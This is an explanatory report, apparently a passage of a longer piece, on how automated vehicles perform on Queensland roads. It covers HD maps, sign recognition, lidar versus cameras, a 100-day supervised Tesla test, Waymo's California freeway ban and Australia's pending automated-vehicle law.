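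The danger Milford described most strongly is that a car gets its position wrong and looks up the wrong section of the map, which can happen even when the map is current. Suppose a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h runs beside a service road with a limit of 60 km/h. A positioning error of 10 or 20 m could give a car on the service road the motorway's limit, even if the map has no mistakes.

The car's cameras could in principle reveal a positioning error, since the signs they detect wouldn't match the map. This check would be unreliable with software like that used in 2019, which made so many mistakes with signs that its detections would have constantly disagreed with the map even when the position was right. A car needs a separate check on its position, such as a second sensor, and it needs to slow down or hand over control when the two position estimates disagree.

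In the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' statement on the review, Milford said that countries differed widely in their approach to HD maps. He said technology companies lead the development of the cars, but governments had more room to take part in the mapping and had done so in Europe. TISA, an international association for traffic and travel information, notes that the review paid particular attention to TN-ITS, a European platform through which road authorities supply data on their roads to map users. The authority acts as the trusted source, so a new speed limit can reach the map from the body that set it.

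RACQ's *Mapping the future of driverless cars in Queensland* concluded that government and business would have to work together. Milford estimated in April 2021 that starting in stages would, within two years, produce a working prototype that map companies, government and possibly the cars themselves could use to share information.

The review proposed two trials, which iMOVE describes as examples of what could follow. In the first, researchers would build their own HD map and test how safely an automated vehicle could drive on Queensland roads with the map continuously available. This would show whether Australia could have its own mapping capability. The second would use the same ZOE cars with a commercial map to test how well government and industry could work together.

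Neither trial appears to have taken place. Besides the road study, the map review and the ZOE2 safety study, iMOVE lists three other projects in the CHAD pilot, covering crowdsourced data for road management, the risks of operating vehicles remotely, and ways to widen an automated vehicle's operational design domain. The last might have involved maps, but iMOVE doesn't present any of them as a trial of HD mapping.

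ZOE2 later collected about 250 hours of driving data for the safety study. Its researchers recommended that regulators restrict where automated vehicles may operate if the technology they need for safety, such as an accurate HD map, isn't available.

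## How commercial and prototype cars have fared on Queensland roads

In 2019, commercial cars read ordinary speed signs much better than ZOE1's software did, but none yet drives in Queensland without a human in charge. In 2026, researchers at the University of Queensland used Tesla's supervised self-driving system every day for more than 100 days and had to intervene on every trip. Overseas, Waymo and Tesla run taxis with nobody at the wheel, though California banned Waymo's taxis from its freeways in November 2026 after several drove into roadworks.

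### Advice for cars with and without lidar

Milford's team expected cars with lidar and HD maps to need only minimal changes to the roads, and cars with neither to need many more. The improvements it listed for cars with neither, such as better-lit signs and clearer lines at intersections and roadworks, correspond closely to ZOE1's failures.

The team also doubted that a car with neither lidar nor HD maps could drive itself at all. According to iMOVE, such a car was "unlikely to provide satisfactory localisation performance". ZOE1's poor camera positioning at night partly supports this. But ZOE1's software matched images to a library, which a car may not need to do to stay in its lane. A human driver steers by the lines and kerbs in view, without knowing the car's coordinates. A camera-based car can do the same if it detects the lines reliably.

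Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, favoured cameras over lidar. At a company event in April 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand" and an unnecessary expense, and said anyone relying on it was doomed. Milford responded in *Elon Musk vs LIDAR. Again*, published by iMOVE on 29 April, that lidar compensated for cameras' weaknesses, such as judging the speed of an oncoming car. Developers used several kinds of sensor partly because camera-only systems were not yet as good as the human eye and the intelligence behind it.

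Milford did not think more sensors always helped. On a curved highway, lidar may detect an oncoming car that seems to be heading straight for the vehicle. A human driver sees the barrier between the two cars and carries on, but an automated car needs a camera or a prior map to supply that context. He called the right balance between lidar and cameras "pathologically difficult" to find in all situations.

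He also allowed that Musk might be right in the end. If cars with many sensors could not achieve the last few per cent of performance needed, the field might shrink, or developers might start again with vision alone. In the short term, though, he expected Musk's predictions to look bad. That forecast held up, since Tesla did not begin testing driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, until December 2025.

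### What commercial systems could read in 2019

Transurban's 2019 trial drove seven commercial cars, at a range of prices, on 5,500 km of south-east Queensland motorways. Many used Mobileye products. The cars could keep to a lane, hold their distance from the vehicle in front and recognise speed signs. Their lane-keeping systems switched off at emergency bays, dashed lines, temporary roadwork markers and flaws in the road surface. These were unscored observations, so they don't give a failure rate for detecting lane lines. iMOVE reports that the cars misread or couldn't read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels.

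The Austroads audit of the same year covered far more road. State governments supplied video, including 4,854 km from Queensland, and a program called RetinaVision searched it for signs and lines. RetinaVision found 49% of the speed signs that human surveyors found on the same roads. The Mobileye product that found 99% worked in real time on a smaller sample of roads.

RetinaVision's 49% is close to ZOE1's 40%, and both programs processed recordings after the drive. The Mobileye result suggests that 2019 technology could read most ordinary speed signs, so the roads probably didn't cause most of ZOE1's misses. The comparison is loose, because the Mobileye sample may have been easier and ZOE1's covered more types of sign and road. The 99% also doesn't measure how often the product reported signs that weren't there.

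Electronic signs are different because commercial products had trouble with them too. More training might help, but if a camera captures the display when it is partly dark, the agency may have to change the sign. Adding lidar and an HD map would not solve the problem, because lidar can't read an illuminated number and the map can't include a limit that an operator changed after it was made. The agency would have to send the current limit to the car or display it in a form that cameras can capture.

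The audit also found that about 6% of Queensland's speed signs were in poor condition, compared with less than 1% in most other jurisdictions, and that 7% were obscured. The software rated 86% of the state's lane lines as low contrast, although people who checked the images rated more of them as medium.

Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019) recommended painting more edge lines and making them stand out better from the road surface, and called edge lines a "no regrets" investment. An agency can follow this advice more easily than the ZOE1 team's because it doesn't have to guess which sensors future cars will carry. Austroads judged highways to be reasonably ready for driver-assistance features, but fewer roads to be fully suitable for automated driving.

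### Road trains and other Australian hazards

After consulting international experts, the ZOE2 researchers chose to study three moving hazards that they considered unique to Australia: road trains (trucks that pull several trailers), kangaroos and wallabies, and two-way traffic on single-lane rural roads.

The researchers found that software could accurately detect and classify road trains when it combined data from several sensors. It had more difficulty with loads that stick out, such as a ladder on the back of a utility vehicle. They favoured fixed rules and an accurate HD map for deciding what to do near a road train, and thought this approach would probably keep the encounter safe. This finding is weaker than the one about detection, because recognising a road train in sensor data doesn't show that a car can meet one safely on a narrow road.

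Milford's team had treated prior maps as greatly helping performance. The ZOE2 team advised limiting the operational design domain where safety technology is missing. Under that advice, the lack of a map could be a reason to keep automated vehicles off a road, which might exclude much of rural Queensland until someone maps it. iMOVE also lists a recommendation that the company responsible for a vehicle should have to show regulators that the vehicle is safe around road trains, as far as is reasonably practicable.

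The researchers left wildlife and single-lane roads for later projects. QUT's *Expanding Operating Design Domain (ODD) of automated vehicles* project, which ran from 2023 to 2025, listed six conditions that might need specific development: wildlife, single-lane roads, road trains, flooded roads, intersections with staggered stop lines, and unusual markings such as wide centre lines. The project planned to address three of them, depending on which had enough data.

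### A supervised Tesla in daily use

Tesla enabled Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in Australia in September 2025. Because Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar, they are the closest match on Queensland's roads to the cars that Milford's team thought would need the most help from road agencies.

*We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes the University of Queensland test of a Tesla Model Y. The researchers recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, including important mistakes in interpreting the road and cases where the driver had to intervene. In many situations the car drove smoothly, with a precision that a human would find hard to match. But it wove from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, and it struggled with complex roundabouts, poorly marked streets and weather that hid the lines.

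Speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones, were a particular weakness, and the researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied. A map that stored the times when each limit applies could help.

Other failures had little to do with signs or road markings. When two lanes merged into one, neither the Tesla nor the car beside it slowed down, and the Tesla's driver had to intervene. Near a railway crossing, the driver braked hard because the Tesla might otherwise have stopped on the tracks behind queued traffic. ZOE1's recordings could not have shown these problems because its software made no driving decisions.

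Zheng, whose university post TMR sponsors, recommends clearer lane markings, more consistent signs, less ambiguous intersections and reliable information about speed limits. Agencies could also repeat a speed sign or bicycle-lane symbol along the road, so that a car that misreads one has another chance to read it correctly. Most of this matches what Milford's team recommended in 2020 for cars without lidar or HD maps. The test did not compare a road before and after such improvements, so it can't show how many of the 500 events they would have prevented.

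Tesla's own account is more favourable. In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026, the company said its cars had driven more than 160 million km in Australia and New Zealand with the supervised system on. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) also quotes Tesla's claim that the system has significantly reduced the risk of crashes by tired, speeding or distracted drivers.

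The two accounts are compatible. Zheng doesn't give the distance the Model Y covered, but if it was 50 km a day, the researchers recorded an event about every 10 km. At that rate, there would be 16 million events in 160 million km, and drivers could have dealt with nearly all of them before anyone was hurt. Tesla's total is evidence of heavy use, but it reflects the car and the driver together, so it isn't evidence of how safe the car would be alone.

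That makes the driver's reaction time important. The ZOE2 researchers concluded from a test-track experiment that people need at least five or six seconds to take over safely after a warning, even if they aren't allowed to do anything else while the car drives. In that time, a car at 60 km/h travels 83 to 100 m. A Tesla driver is supposed to be watching already and may react faster, but may also get no warning. The University of Melbourne's *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here* quotes Tesla's requirement that the driver be ready to act immediately at all times, and adds that dark sunglasses can confuse the camera that monitors the driver.

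### Driverless taxis and roadworks overseas

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses cameras, lidar and detailed prior maps, the combination that Milford's team favoured. It carries passengers without a driver in London, Tokyo and many American cities. According to company data in Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia*, its cars had travelled 204 million km by September 2025, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These figures are much better evidence about driverless cars than Tesla's Australian total, because no driver was there to correct the car's mistakes. However, they come from the places where Waymo chose to operate, not from roads with kangaroos and road trains.

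Waymo introduced freeway driving later than driving on other roads. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had allowed it in five of its 13 US areas. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones.

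Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred in May, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's Californian freeway rides that year.

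Neither the company nor the regulator has publicly blamed an outdated map, but roadworks are where a prior map is most likely to be wrong, as Milford had warned. The incidents also suggest that "minimal changes" is optimistic advice to give a road agency, even when the cars have lidar. An agency may not need to repaint intersections for these cars, but it would at least need to publish accurate, current information about closed lanes.

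The ZOE2 researchers had tested something similar in a simulation based on the car's behaviour on a test track. When the car received a radio message that roadworks had closed its lane, it was significantly more likely to change lanes successfully, and a human had to take over less often. The likelihood of crashes and near crashes did not change. On this evidence, such messages would keep traffic moving, but there is less reason to use them as a safety measure.

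Tesla challenges the 2020 conclusions more directly. In 2026 it began rolling out the Cybercab, a taxi with no pedals or steering wheel, in the United States. If these cars prove safe, Milford's team will have been wrong to doubt that a car could position itself well enough without lidar or HD maps. The rollout shows that Tesla is prepared to run them without a driver, but not how often they fail. The Queensland test also gives reason for caution about the company's supervised system. Waymo's record weakens Musk's claim that companies relying on lidar were doomed.

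### Australian law and proposed trials

After Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving car company, in 2022, Milford told the Australian broadcaster SBS that laws had to protect the public from "irresponsible companies". But he warned that overly strict rules could discourage companies from bringing useful technology to Australia.

As of December 2026, the federal government is still developing an Automated Vehicle Safety Law to allow driverless vehicles on public roads, where existing rules assume that every vehicle has a driver. The National Transport Commission first proposed a framework in 2016, and the ZOE2 researchers urged governments to have the law and a national regulator in place by 2026. In early 2026, the government's timetable pointed to 2027. In an October submission, Tesla gave 2029 as the expected start. The company is lobbying for a faster timetable, so its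 date is not neutral, but it suggests that the law has been delayed.

Tesla has asked the government to support a trial in 2027 and to approve local tests until the law is ready. It has been showing the Cybercab in its Australian showrooms but can't test it on the roads. The Transport Workers Union wants human drivers to keep 95% of transport jobs early in any rollout, and at least 85% later.

Waymo has met federal officials and has reportedly discussed a Sydney launch with the New South Wales government. It had hoped to begin testing in Australia in 2026, which would probably have required a state's approval. Its spokesperson Ethan Teicher told The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, that the company had no "specific plans or a timeline to share" for Australia.
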